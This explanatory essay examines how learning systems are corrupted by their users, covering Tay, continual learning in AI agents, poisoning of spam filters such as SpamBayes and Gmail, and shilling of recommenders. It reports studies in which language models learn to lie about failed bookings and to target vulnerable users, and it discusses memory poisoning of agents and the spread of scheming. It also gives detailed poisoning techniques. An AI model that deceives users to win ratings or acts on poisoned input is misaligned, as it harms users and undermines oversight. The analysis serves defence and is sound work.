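Iterating in public doesn't require online learning, though. Microsoft's engineers could have read the conversations and released a better-behaved bot some months later. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make the stronger claim that agents should keep learning while in use. They are writing about reinforcement learning in general, where most systems stop learning at release and are retrained once their performance drops. They identify four sources of change that an agent faces after release, and conclude that the best deployed agents never stop adapting.

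The case also depends on defences that work well enough, and Bursztein describes some from an operator's perspective. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. Rather than stopping the filter from learning, he recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each user's reports less weight as they send more. He also recommends that before releasing a new version, staff run it on the same traffic as the old one to see how much has changed, and check that it passes a fixed test set of known attacks and normal content. Operators should always check that feedback is authentic before imposing a penalty based on it.

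Bursztein writes that, despite these measures, an unpredictable attack will eventually get past a classifier and do serious damage, so staff should rehearse their response and be able to halt the system while they repair it. Defences also change what attackers do. Limits on how often one account or internet address can act have helped create a busy black market in accounts and addresses. His two positions are compatible because attackers who are certain to try may still fail.

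For agents, this suggests releasing them with quotas, tests and a way to roll back, and then maintaining them. But this approach depends on the operator being able to recover from each failure. A few spam messages do little harm, while a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to reverse. Bursztein's tools also suit a service with heavy traffic and fairly clear right answers. An agent working for a single office has far fewer cases to compare, and it would be hard to write a fixed test set for something like discretion.

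### The objective does more damage than the attackers

The arguments so far are all about people who mean harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a system can learn to do harm even when no user intends it. People sometimes reward things that are bad for them, such as flattery or a false claim they can't check, so a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter and deceive. In a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll says such a system has an incentive to get positive feedback "by any means necessary", even though thumbs-up ratings from users look like a reasonable goal.

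To test this, the team trained small language models on feedback from users simulated by language models. The team mostly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations. According to the team's blog post of the same title, the 1/16 of conversations that the simulated users rated highest got a thumbs-up, and the 1/16 they rated lowest got a thumbs-down. The team trained the model on those labels before the next round.

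In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed, which the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit. It learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest.

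Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor triggered by a type of user, which the model learned "without requiring malicious attacker intent". Filtering the training data helped only partly. When the team used another model to remove harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips.

The main limit on this evidence is that the users were simulated. The team concedes that simulated users don't represent real users in every setting, but argues that it is enough if a small minority of real people behave this way. That is plausible for flattery, and it hardly matters for the failed booking, because no user could have seen the error. But the 2% result comes only from the therapy setting, where the vulnerable users' background descriptions gave the model a cue it could learn to recognise.

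The experiments also don't compare honest users with attackers. The team lists malicious feedback as one of four reasons feedback goes wrong but doesn't say which does the most damage. The claim that ordinary users cause *more* drift than attackers therefore has no named proponent. The main argument for it is that honest users far outnumber attackers, use the system every day, and give operators no reason to exclude them. There are also examples from real products. Cursor's Composer learned to make broken requests because of a gap in its reward rule, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become too flattering.

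If the argument is right, identity checks and limits on each account would miss most of the problem, because each honest user contributes only a little. Developers would need to change what counts as success, for example by training a booking agent on whether a ticket exists rather than on whether the customer seemed pleased.

### Would learning on the job arrive suddenly?

These views will matter more if agents start to learn much more than they do now. Lawfare, an online publication about law and security, reports that no AI lab has released a general-purpose model that updates itself from everyday use. Researchers call this ability continual learning, and they disagree about how soon models will have it and how dangerous it will be.

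Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that language models can't replace most office workers mainly because they don't learn on the job. A human editor notices small mistakes and improves over months, but a model loses what it learned about Patel's preferences when the session ends. Once models can learn this way, he expects "a huge discontinuity" in their value, because all the copies of a model could pool what they learn, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. An author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied with even odds by the end of 2028.

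Patel is writing about usefulness, but pooling would spread bad lessons just as quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the jump might be less rapid if learning efficiently from a few examples takes a lot of computing power.

Seth Herd is more directly concerned with danger. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), he argues that lasting memory could let an agent change how it applies its values, slowly or quickly. Suppose a developer trains an agent to be helpful and harmless to people. While working on something else, the agent concludes that some animals or AIs also count as people and saves that conclusion. Its stated values stay the same, but it now acts on them very differently, without any attacker or careless user being involved. Herd thinks developers would want to block this kind of learning but would struggle to separate it from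 useful learning, such as remembering where to file a report.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a worse version in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. An AI that starts out well-behaved, or schemes only occasionally, might become a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. Redwood's later *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* predicts that this risk will grow steadily as AIs become more capable and companies let them keep more information from one task to the next.

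Some people expect the memory of Tay to keep developers cautious. Goedecke, in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, comes closest to this position. He says companies know how to update a model's weights while people use it, and that danger is one reason they don't offer this. He writes that prompt injection is already a problem and "weights injection" would be worse, and he mentions Tay as a reminder of what can go wrong. But he also gives reasons that don't involve attackers. Training without close human supervision often makes a model worse, and customers might lose everything their model had learned when they upgraded to the next one.

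Goedecke is explaining why companies hold back today, not predicting that they always will. None of these writers clearly makes that prediction, but someone could argue for it as follows. A public failure embarrasses the company behind the product, and business customers want a model that behaves the same way next month. A developer can address both concerns by keeping the weights frozen, and it has little reason to be the first to unfreeze them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, published in 2026, expresses only a hope that companies won't release agents to the public if updates can take them arbitrarily far from the version the company tested.

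Caution may not last. Patel thinks companies have an incentive to release new abilities quickly, so he expects the public to see a broken early version of continual learning before a good one. Developers have also been less cautious about memory than about weights. Several already sell assistants that remember their users, and memory is what worries Herd. Even a cautious company might not have a clear point at which to stop. *AI 2027* predicts a gradual change, in which developers retrain on data from real work every week and eventually every day.

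Patel finds the broken early versions reassuring because he thinks they will give everyone plenty of warning. That depends on whether people can see the failures. Tay's was public within hours, but Goedecke describes an attacker who plants backdoors in as many learning agents as possible and waits until one of them gains access to something valuable, such as a payment system. Until then, the agents would seem to work normally, so their developers would have no failure to learn from.

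### Where the views part

The sharpest disagreement is over whether attackers eventually capture systems that are being defended. Tay's case can't settle this because Tay was poorly defended and may not have learned. If capture is only a matter of time, attackers should have captured spam filters and recommenders after years of trying, despite limits on each user and tests before release. If hostile input is a constant but manageable problem, those systems should have performed badly at times and then recovered. Ottenheimer and Thomas make no prediction about this because their argument is about one bot.

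People also disagree about how much bad input it takes to corrupt a model. Bursztein wants to keep any small group from supplying a large fraction of the training data, which protects a system if the attacker's share matters. The blog post on targeted manipulation suggests that the number of examples may matter more. A language model can talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris, and it might likewise learn to target a small group of users from a small part of its data. In that case, adding more honest users wouldn't weaken what the model learned from the bad examples.

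Much depends on whether a system can judge the people it learns from. Yampolskiy's advice to teach a system what is inappropriate assumes that, once taught, it can. Greenblatt, replying to Patel, lists this kind of judgement among the things AIs do worse than humans. They are less able to tell whether they did a task well, especially when training rewards them for convincing themselves that they did. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models that had learned to give harmful advice almost always justified it in their private reasoning as good for the user, so such models would be poor judges of what they were being taught.

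Finally, an operator can treat bad lessons as a routine problem only if someone notices them in time. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on the model that had learned to target 2% of its users, and it scored about the same as before training. Lasting memory makes testing harder still. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that testers can't easily recreate, before release, the months of experience an agent will gain afterward. An attacker could also feed an agent harmful examples one at a time that a filter might have caught as a set. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so later learning could gradually overwrite it. A model that refused to write malicious software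 before release might agree to do so months later, and its original test results would not show the change.

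## Spam filters under attack

Email filters are a good test of whether attackers eventually capture every system that learns from the public. The filters are known to learn, and spammers have had a financial motive to corrupt them for over twenty years. Researchers have attacked free filters on their own computers and published the steps. People who defended large mail services have also described attacks on live filters, but in much less detail.

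### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes, a free filter, had over 700,000 downloads when Nelson and colleagues attacked it in 2008. It learns from messages that someone has labelled as spam or as "ham", the field's word for legitimate mail. For each word w, it calculates a score:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those emails that contain the word w. The score is 0 for a word that appears only in ham, 1 for a word that appears only in spam, and 0.5 for a word that is equally common in both. Each email counts once, however many times it repeats the word.

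Suppose an organisation has trained its filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. One word, perhaps the name of a small supplier, appears in 10 legitimate emails and no spam, so its score is 0. An attacker then sends 101 emails containing that name, and the filter learns from them as spam. N_S rises to 5,101 and N_S(w) to 101, which gives

P(w) = 5,000·101 / (5,000·101 + 5,101·10) ≈ 0.91.

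The supplier's name is now strong evidence of spam. The same 101 messages affect a common word much less. If a word appears in 1,000 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails, they raise its score only from about 0.05 to 0.13. An attacker therefore needs few messages to turn a rare word into evidence of spam, and rare words such as names and jargon are often the best evidence that a message is legitimate.

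A score based on only a few messages is unreliable, so SpamBayes blends it with a preset starting value x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s sets how much weight the starting value x gets. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, for example, the score for the supplier's name still rises from about 0.05 to 0.90, because blending protects against one or two odd messages but not a hundred.

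To classify a new email, SpamBayes picks up to 150 words with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then uses a statistical test to combine their scores into one number. By default, it labels the message ham if that number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. A filter that marks most real mail as unsure is nearly as bad as one that marks it as spam, because the user has to sort the messages by hand.

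### A whole dictionary in every message

Paul Graham, an early champion of this kind of filter, argued in 2002 that spammers couldn't work out which innocent words marked a particular person's real mail, because the names of friends and the terms used at work are different for everyone. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) quotes this argument while reviewing the evidence on both sides. But an attacker who can fit a whole dictionary into one email has much less need to guess which words those are.

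Nelson and colleagues tested an attack that makes a spam filter block real mail. The attacker sends the victim emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter correctly learns these emails as spam, but it then treats every word in them as a stronger sign of spam and starts blocking real mail that uses the same words. The attack works even if nobody reads the emails. Once the filter blocks enough real mail, its owner will switch it off and see all the spam.

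The team drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on messages from the energy company Enron with spam added. They trained SpamBayes on nine-tenths of the sample and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until every message had been tested. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, because these include slang and misspellings that a dictionary leaves out.

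The Usenet version of the attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail with 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training data. The team judged that most users would gain nothing from such a filter. They also simulated an attacker who could include every possible word, and the filter soon labelled all legitimate mail as spam.

The figure of 1% makes the attack sound smaller than it was, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so the attacker had supplied over 85% of the training data by word count. A program can also easily detect an email that contains a dictionary, though a busy person might miss it.

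In a message to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each email. The formula shows why this could help. If SpamBayes learned only 1,000 words per message, an attacker would need 90 messages to include every word on the Usenet list once. Putting every word in 101 messages would take about 9,000 messages, nearly as many as in the organisation's entire training set.

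### Blocking one chosen email

A limit on words wouldn't help much against the team's other attack, which needs far fewer words. The attacker wants the filter to block one particular email, such as a rival's bid for a contract. He sends spam containing words he expects the bid to use, including the names of the rival, its products and its staff. Bids often follow a template, which makes the words easier to guess.

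Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack emails to a clean inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. Spam scores for the guessed words rose steeply, while scores for the other words fell only slightly, so a few correct guesses outweighed many misses.

The team is less clear about how many emails this attack needs. In the 2008 paper, 100 attack emails with half the target's words guessed made the filter misclassify the target 32% of the time. Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), describes what seems to be the same test but reports a success rate of nearly 100%. The thesis averages over 200 runs and gives the attack emails more realistic headers, but Barreno doesn't say whether this accounts for the difference.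 Both results show that the attack works, but neither is precise enough to estimate how many emails a real attacker would have to send.

### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before the filter learns from a message, RONI measures how much harm the message would do. For each new message, the defender draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the existing pool. He trains one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then counts how many more mistakes the second makes on the test emails. He repeats this five times with fresh samples and rejects the message if the average harm is too great.

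The harm is easier to see in the tiny training set than in the full one. With 10 spam and 10 legitimate emails, one dictionary email raises the score of a word seen in a single legitimate email from 0 to about 0.48. In the full set of 10,000, the same email would raise the score of the supplier's name from 0 to only about 0.09.

The team tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. RONI caught every attack email and flagged no ordinary spam. Each dictionary email reduced the filter's correct decisions on about 25 legitimate test emails by an average of at least 6.8. The most harmful ordinary spam reduced them by 4.4, so a simple cut-off between these numbers separated the two groups.

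Nelson and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary, and they didn't check whether RONI would also reject unusual but legitimate mail. A later experiment suggests that it might. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) applied RONI to a system in which many participants each use their own data to train a shared model to recognise handwritten digits. RONI gave a failing score to every participant except an honest one who held images of the digit 1, so it also failed honest participants whose data didn't resemble the defender's test data.

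RONI also failed against the attack on one chosen email. The rival's bid hasn't arrived yet, so it can't be among the 50 test emails, and the attack does little harm to the filtering of other emails. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) points out that attackers may also get past RONI with messages that do damage only in combination, because RONI examines them one at a time.

The 2008 paper doesn't report how much computation RONI needs, but its procedure allows a rough count. Five rounds with two filters each require ten training runs per message, or 100,000 runs a week for an organisation that receives 10,000 emails in that time. SpamBayes can manage this because it trains by counting the words in about 20 emails. A modern filter built on a large neural network would take far longer to train each time. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*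 (2020) says that defences of this kind scale poorly for that reason. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) timed RONI on a housing dataset at 15.69 seconds, against 0.02 seconds for the method it proposed. The paper describes both times as reasonable, but the difference would matter to a service with millions of users.

The defender also needs some data he knows is clean. If the attacker's mail is already in the pool, RONI compares one corrupted filter with another. According to *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect. A defender who could collect enough of it could train the filter on that data alone.

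Nelson and colleagues tried a different defence that doesn't examine individual messages. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so they let the filter raise its cut-offs to match. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker had sent only 1% of the messages.

### Did spammers use these attacks?

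Two years before the SpamBayes experiments, Graham-Cumming had tried to find out whether poisoning was a real threat. He noticed that opinions depended on what people sold. Two companies whose filters didn't use this method said poisoning worked, while a company whose filter did use it said poisoning had little effect. Graham-Cumming wasn't neutral either, since he worked on POPFile, a free filter that used the same method, but he published attacks on his own software, which counts in his favour.

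One way to evade a spam filter is to add innocent words to a message. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested this against two filters they had trained on mail that Hotmail users had labelled. They could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words. If they could send test messages and see which got through, they needed only 30. Frequent retraining was an effective response in their early tests, and freezing a filter would give up that defence. Graham-Cumming reports that retraining worked even when some of the new training data came from the attacker.

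Graham-Cumming cites a 2004 report on poisoning by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. The filter's precision, the share of messages it calls spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The researchers proposed ignoring common words or treating them as neutral.

Graham-Cumming then invented an attack to get spam through. Some filters score a word by the share of all known spam that contains it. If an attacker floods such a filter with spam containing nothing but a random string of letters, the total grows and the score of every real spam word falls. He tested this with 10,075 of his own emails on a filter that retrained itself on its own verdicts. After 341,700 junk messages, the share of spam it caught had dropped from 99.80% to under 97%. He calculated that the attack had delivered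 101 extra spam emails, which works out to more than 3,000 junk messages for each one. The attack also made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", though he added that people should keep looking for new attacks before spammers found them.

He found an easier attack himself within five months. Unlike SpamBayes, POPFile counted every repetition of a word. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) sent it three spam emails, each with one common word ("thanks", "next" or "end") repeated 1,000 times. POPFile let them through because all three words were slightly more common in real mail than in spam. The user then corrected the mistakes, as POPFile users are supposed to. The filter learned to treat all three words as signs of spam and began to block a friendly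 note that contained them. The attackers had chosen the words to match that note, but a spammer who sent hundreds of messages could hit common words like these by chance. Because the damage came from an honest user's corrections, checking whether users were genuine wouldn't have helped, but limiting how many times a word counts in one message would have.

Neither this attack nor sending 101 dictionary emails is impractical, but both fit the other half of Graham-Cumming's verdict, because a simple limit in the code would defeat the POPFile attack and make the dictionary attack much harder. The experiments can't show whether anyone tried these attacks outside a laboratory. Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 report, said in 2008 that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since.

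Spammers had little reason to poison a filter. A spammer who ruins someone's filter does all the work, while every other spammer benefits too, and nobody benefits if the victim switches to a different filter. Training a filter to block a rival's bid is worth more to the attacker, but few people would have the motive, and the victim might never find out.

### False votes on live services

Large mail services let users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" and train their filters on these labels. This gave spammers a better target, because a spammer who can cast enough false "not spam" votes gets his own mail delivered.

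In *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, Hearn (2014), who had spent about four and a half years on Gmail's anti-abuse team, describes how its spam filter worked. The filter gave each sender a reputation from 0 to 100, based on how often people and the filter itself judged the sender's mail to be legitimate. Later it also scored other features of a message, such as the websites it linked to. At first Google calculated reputations in batches, which took hours. Mail from unknown senders had to go through in the meantime, so spammers tried to finish sending before their reputations were updated. Google replaced the batches with a system that updated scores continuously, so in this case online learning was safer than batch retraining.

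Anyone could open a free account, and spammers exploited this by signing up for accounts, sending mail to themselves and marking it as "not spam". Hearn calls this a Sybil attack and says it was "not a theoretical problem".

Gmail responded by making accounts harder to get. It blocked automated sign-ups and required suspicious users to provide a phone number. According to Hearn, the black-market price of a thousand Gmail accounts rose from about $25 to about $100. He thought it would be hard to push the price higher, because at that price spammers could afford to buy SIM cards in bulk to pass the phone check.

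Spammers could also steal accounts from real people, which sign-up checks don't prevent. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using networks of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Existing methods for finding hijacked accounts missed this behaviour. The team developed a method that groups accounts by how they vote. It identified 1.1 million accounts as probably hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

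The study shows that spammers were coordinating to manipulate the filter on a large scale, with some success. Their false votes let them send from the same internet addresses for longer before the filter blocked them. That was a real benefit to the spammers, but they were still far from controlling what the filter learned.

### Gmail's countermeasures

Attacks on Gmail's filter continued in the winter of 2017–18, when Bursztein counted at least four large attempts. He wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead the filter with false reports. He recommended three countermeasures, each of which covers a gap that the others leave.

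One defense is to cap each user's influence on the training data. Suppose a spammer controls 1,000 accounts and each reports 500 spam emails as legitimate, for a total of 500,000 false reports. If only the first five reports from each account count, the total drops to 5,000. To get back to 500,000, the spammer would need 100,000 accounts, which would cost about $10,000 at the price Hearn describes. Bursztein's alternative is to give each additional report from an account less weight. If the second report counted half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 500 reports from one account would count as about seven.

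A cap also reduces the influence of an honest person who carefully reports every piece of spam. Operators can't avoid this tradeoff, because they need user reports to correct the filter's mistakes. Hearn wrote that Gmail gave users' reports much more weight than the filter's automatic judgements, and that this let the filter correct itself. Bursztein warns operators not to give too much weight to the errors that users report.

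Comparing the new filter with the old one on the same traffic catches sudden changes. If the two versions normally classify one message in a thousand differently and that rises to twenty, staff can look at the messages involved. The comparison can't show whether the change is good or bad, since a filter that has learned to catch a new type of spam will also classify messages differently from the old one. It can also miss slow poisoning, because each version may differ only slightly from the last.

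The fixed test set helps with slow poisoning. It stays the same between versions, so many small shifts in the wrong direction eventually make the filter fail the test. But it protects only the kinds of mail that someone thought to include. An attack on one company's bid would pass for the same reason it passed RONI.

Bursztein says Gmail combines a reputation system, two different classifiers and some techniques that he keeps secret. Spammers who skew one of them still have to get past the rest. SpamAssassin, a free filter, uses a SpamBayes-style learner as one of several components, so Barreno expects that his team's attacks might have only a small effect on it overall.

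Bursztein doesn't say how much the four attempts changed the filter or how much spam got through as a result. His count includes only attacks that Google noticed. Hearn wrote in 2014 that, from Gmail's point of view, one could plausibly say the spam war had been won, "for now, at least". Both men worked on Google's defenses, and neither published data that an outsider could check.

Users can't reliably tell whether a spam filter has been poisoned. In *Gmail spam filtering suddenly marking everything as spam?*, an undated thread on the forum Hacker News, someone complained that Gmail was flagging almost all automated mail, such as receipts, and asked whether Google had broken something. A successful poisoning attack could look the same to users.

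Even so, in 2018 Gmail was still learning from its users' reports and still working as a mail service, although spammers had money at stake, years to practise and access to huge numbers of accounts. This is evidence against the view that attackers always capture an open learner eventually, and it fits better with the view that hostile input is a continuing problem that operators can manage. The laboratory results don't contradict this. A few hundred emails, or even three, can corrupt a filter that has no limits on what it learns, but the researchers often found a simple fix for the particular attack, though Nelson and colleagues had no good defence against the attack on one chosen email.

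The evidence from Hearn and Bursztein also predates spammers' cheap access to language models, which can produce many variations of a message and might make false reports harder to group together.

### What an agent would be missing

According to Hearn, Google could defend Gmail because the filter saw enormous amounts of good and bad mail and learned fast, and because Google could control who held an account. He adds that central control makes everything far easier, because the operator can change any part of the system at any time. An agent that learns on the job may have few of these advantages.

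An agent that pays invoices for a company with 20 employees might receive an email saying that a supplier has a new bank account, and save the details in its memory. Gmail can weigh one false report against thousands of honest ones about the same sender, but nobody else has told this agent anything about the supplier's bank account. Capping each sender's influence wouldn't help, because the attacker needs to teach the agent only one thing. Comparing the agent's behaviour before and after the email would show no difference until the supplier's next invoice arrived. The attack on a rival's bid got past RONI in the same way, because it affected only a message that hadn't arrived yet.

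Anyone can send the agent an invoice without having an account with the company that runs it, so the company can't deter attackers by making accounts more expensive. Gmail's attackers, by contrast, had to buy or steal accounts before they could vote. The company could let the agent learn only from its own employees, but the agent would then miss a real change of bank account unless an employee passed it on.

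Gmail also had the unusual advantage of defining spam as, in Hearn's words, "whatever our users say spam is", so an honest majority can't be wrong. By contrast, whether a bank account belongs to a supplier doesn't depend on how many people say it does, and someone has to phone the supplier to find out.

A firm that sells agents to thousands of companies could regain some of Gmail's ability to compare messages across users. If the same false bank details reached several customers, the firm could spot the pattern and warn the others, but it would have to read their mail to do so. Hearn's main argument in 2014 was that end-to-end encryption, which prevents a mail service from reading its users' messages, would cripple spam filtering because the service could no longer tell whether a report described a real email. A law firm or a hospital may well insist on similar privacy for its agents, and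 the seller could not then compare its messages with other customers'.

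## Fake ratings and recommendations

A recommender system decides what to suggest to one person from what other people have rated, viewed or bought. A seller who misleads a recommender can help only his own product, whereas someone who ruins a spam filter mostly helps other spammers. According to Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a side market developed around Digg, a site that recommended news articles, where people could pay to have their articles rated highly.

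### Moving an average

The simplest systems only average the ratings. If an item has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker adds k five-star ratings, the new average is

(n·m + 5k) / (n + k)

If ten fake accounts each give five stars to an item with 20 ratings averaging 3.0, its average rises to 3.67 (110/30). The same ten accounts would raise an item with 2,000 ratings averaging 3.0 only to 3.01 (6,050/2,010), and raising it to 3.67 would take 1,000 accounts. An attacker therefore needs few accounts to manipulate new and rarely rated items, which are often the ones a seller most wants to promote.

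An operator can reduce the effect as SpamBayes does, by blending in a preset starting value. If the site counts 50 imaginary three-star ratings for every item, the ten accounts raise the item with 20 ratings to only 3.25. But honest praise also counts for less, so a new item with 20 sincere ratings averaging 4.5 would show a score of 3.43.

### Fake users with believable tastes

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Suppose Anna gives films 3.5 stars on average. Five people whose past ratings resemble hers each rate a new film one star below their own average, so the system predicts that Anna will give it 2.5. An attacker then creates ten accounts whose past ratings resemble Anna's just as closely. These accounts average 3.6 stars and give the new film 5, which is 1.4 above their average. The 15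 ratings are now, on average, 0.6 above each rater's own average, so the prediction for Anna rises to 4.1.

To look similar to Anna, the fake accounts have to rate other films believably. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested how much knowledge this takes. They used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a recommendation site that their research group runs. They chose 22 target films, ranging from one with no ratings to one with 2,654, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users.

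Each fake user rated every film in the collection. They gave the target films 5 stars to promote them or 1 star to demote them. For the other films, some fake users picked random ratings around 3.6, the average for the whole site, while others picked random ratings around each film's own average, which MovieLens publishes. Lam and Riedl counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40 suggestions, because half of the searches for recommendations on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films.

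Lam and Riedl tested two methods. The user-based method works like the example with Anna. The item-based method finds films similar to the new one and predicts Anna's rating from her ratings of those films. The table gives the average number of target films in a user's top 40, calculated from the percentage changes that Lam and Riedl report.

| Attack with 100 fake users | User-based | Item-based |
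|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Promote, random ratings | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Promote, ratings near each film's average | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Bury, random ratings | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Bury, ratings near each film's average | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fake users made up about 1.3% of all users, yet with the user-based method they filled more than a quarter of the average top 40 with films of their choice. Even 25 of them got about eight target films onto the list. The attack had much less effect on the item-based method, probably because that method relies on Anna's own ratings, so fake users can only change which films count as similar. With the item-based method, accounts that used random ratings to try to push the films down the list made them appear about four times as often, and Lam and Riedl weren't sure why. An attacker who doesn't know which method a site uses could therefore end up helping a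 rival.

With the user-based method, the films with the fewest ratings gained the most places in the top 40, as would be expected if the system averaged all ratings. But a film's popularity had little relation to how far its predicted rating moved. A personalised system doesn't average everyone's ratings, so 2,000 honest ratings protect a film less than they would in a simple average. One reviewer of the paper suspected that the method was fragile because it used only the 20 most similar users. Lam and Riedl repeated some tests with the 500 most similar users and found that the attack worked slightly better.

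The operator might not notice any of this. The average error of the system's predictions rose by at most 0.023 stars, and MovieLens shows predictions only in half-star steps. Checking overall accuracy can reveal a damaged spam filter, but it could easily miss an attack on 22 of 3,404 films.

Lam and Riedl's fake users were also easy to catch because each rated 3,404 films, which few real people do. More careful attackers would rate fewer, but that might make them less effective. A long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were promoting new films dishonestly, so Lam and Riedl searched the site's real ratings for signs of this but found none.

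Later work supports Lam and Riedl's finding that the choice of method matters. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, found that common nearest-neighbour methods, which include both of Lam and Riedl's, can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while two classes they call linear and asymptotically linear are relatively robust. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) attacked recommenders that represent users and items as a network. When fake users made up 1% of the total, a target item reached 580 times as many real users in certain scenarios. The effect of such an increase depends on the starting point, since an item previously shown to one person would reach 580, which might still be a small share of a large site's users.

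### Faked visits on live sites

Shops and video sites also learn from items that people view together. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, studied lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". The site counts how often people visit two items in the same session, then divides by a measure of how popular the items are, so that a bestseller doesn't appear beside everything. One common version, which Amazon's engineers have described, is

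similarity = (visits to both) / √(visits to one × visits to the other)

Suppose a product has 5,000 visits, and the last item on its list has 10,000 visits, 200 of them shared with the product. The similarity is 200/√(5,000 × 10,000), or about 0.028. A seller wants to replace that item with his own, which has 100 visits, none shared with the product. He runs a script that opens both pages in turn. After 23 rounds, his item's similarity is 23/√(5,023 × 123), or about 0.029, and it takes the place on the list. His 23 fake shared visits produce a higher score than 200 real ones because his item had so few visits before. YouTube's published version divides by the product of the two counts without taking the square root. This favours obscure items even more, so YouTube excluded videos with very few views.

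Yang, Gong and Cai tried this on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. For each site they chose 40 items at random, 20 to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating numbers the sites kept hidden, then attacked for three weeks from a single computer. A service costing about $10 a month let them switch between internet addresses around the world. On YouTube they sent about 2,400 fake joint visits every 12 hours and let each video play for about three minutes to make the view more likely to count.

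After three weeks, each promoted video appeared beside an average of more than 200 other videos, which together had more than 600,000 views. The team had mostly picked videos with 500 to 10,000 views, since popular ones took more visits to attack. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared beside more than 20 others. Demoting an item took more work than promoting one on every site, because the attackers had to promote several other items to push it off a list.

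This is stronger evidence than Lam and Riedl's, because the sites were real and had whatever protection their operators thought necessary. None of them had shown the script a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to block automated visitors. But the team measured places on lists, not clicks or sales. On Amazon, their method also worked only for products with fewer than about five recent sales, because Amazon replaced the list of viewed items with "Items frequently bought together" once sales picked up. The team excluded the products whose lists had changed and didn't try to fake purchases, which they considered too expensive.

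It is also unclear how well these results apply to newer systems. Yang, Gong and Cai didn't know whether their attack would work on the deep-learning recommender that Google had recently described for YouTube. Fake profiles remain a concern in the industry. In the Data Skeptic podcast episode *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Aditya Chichani, a machine-learning engineer at Walmart, discusses how attackers use them to promote items or sabotage competitors.

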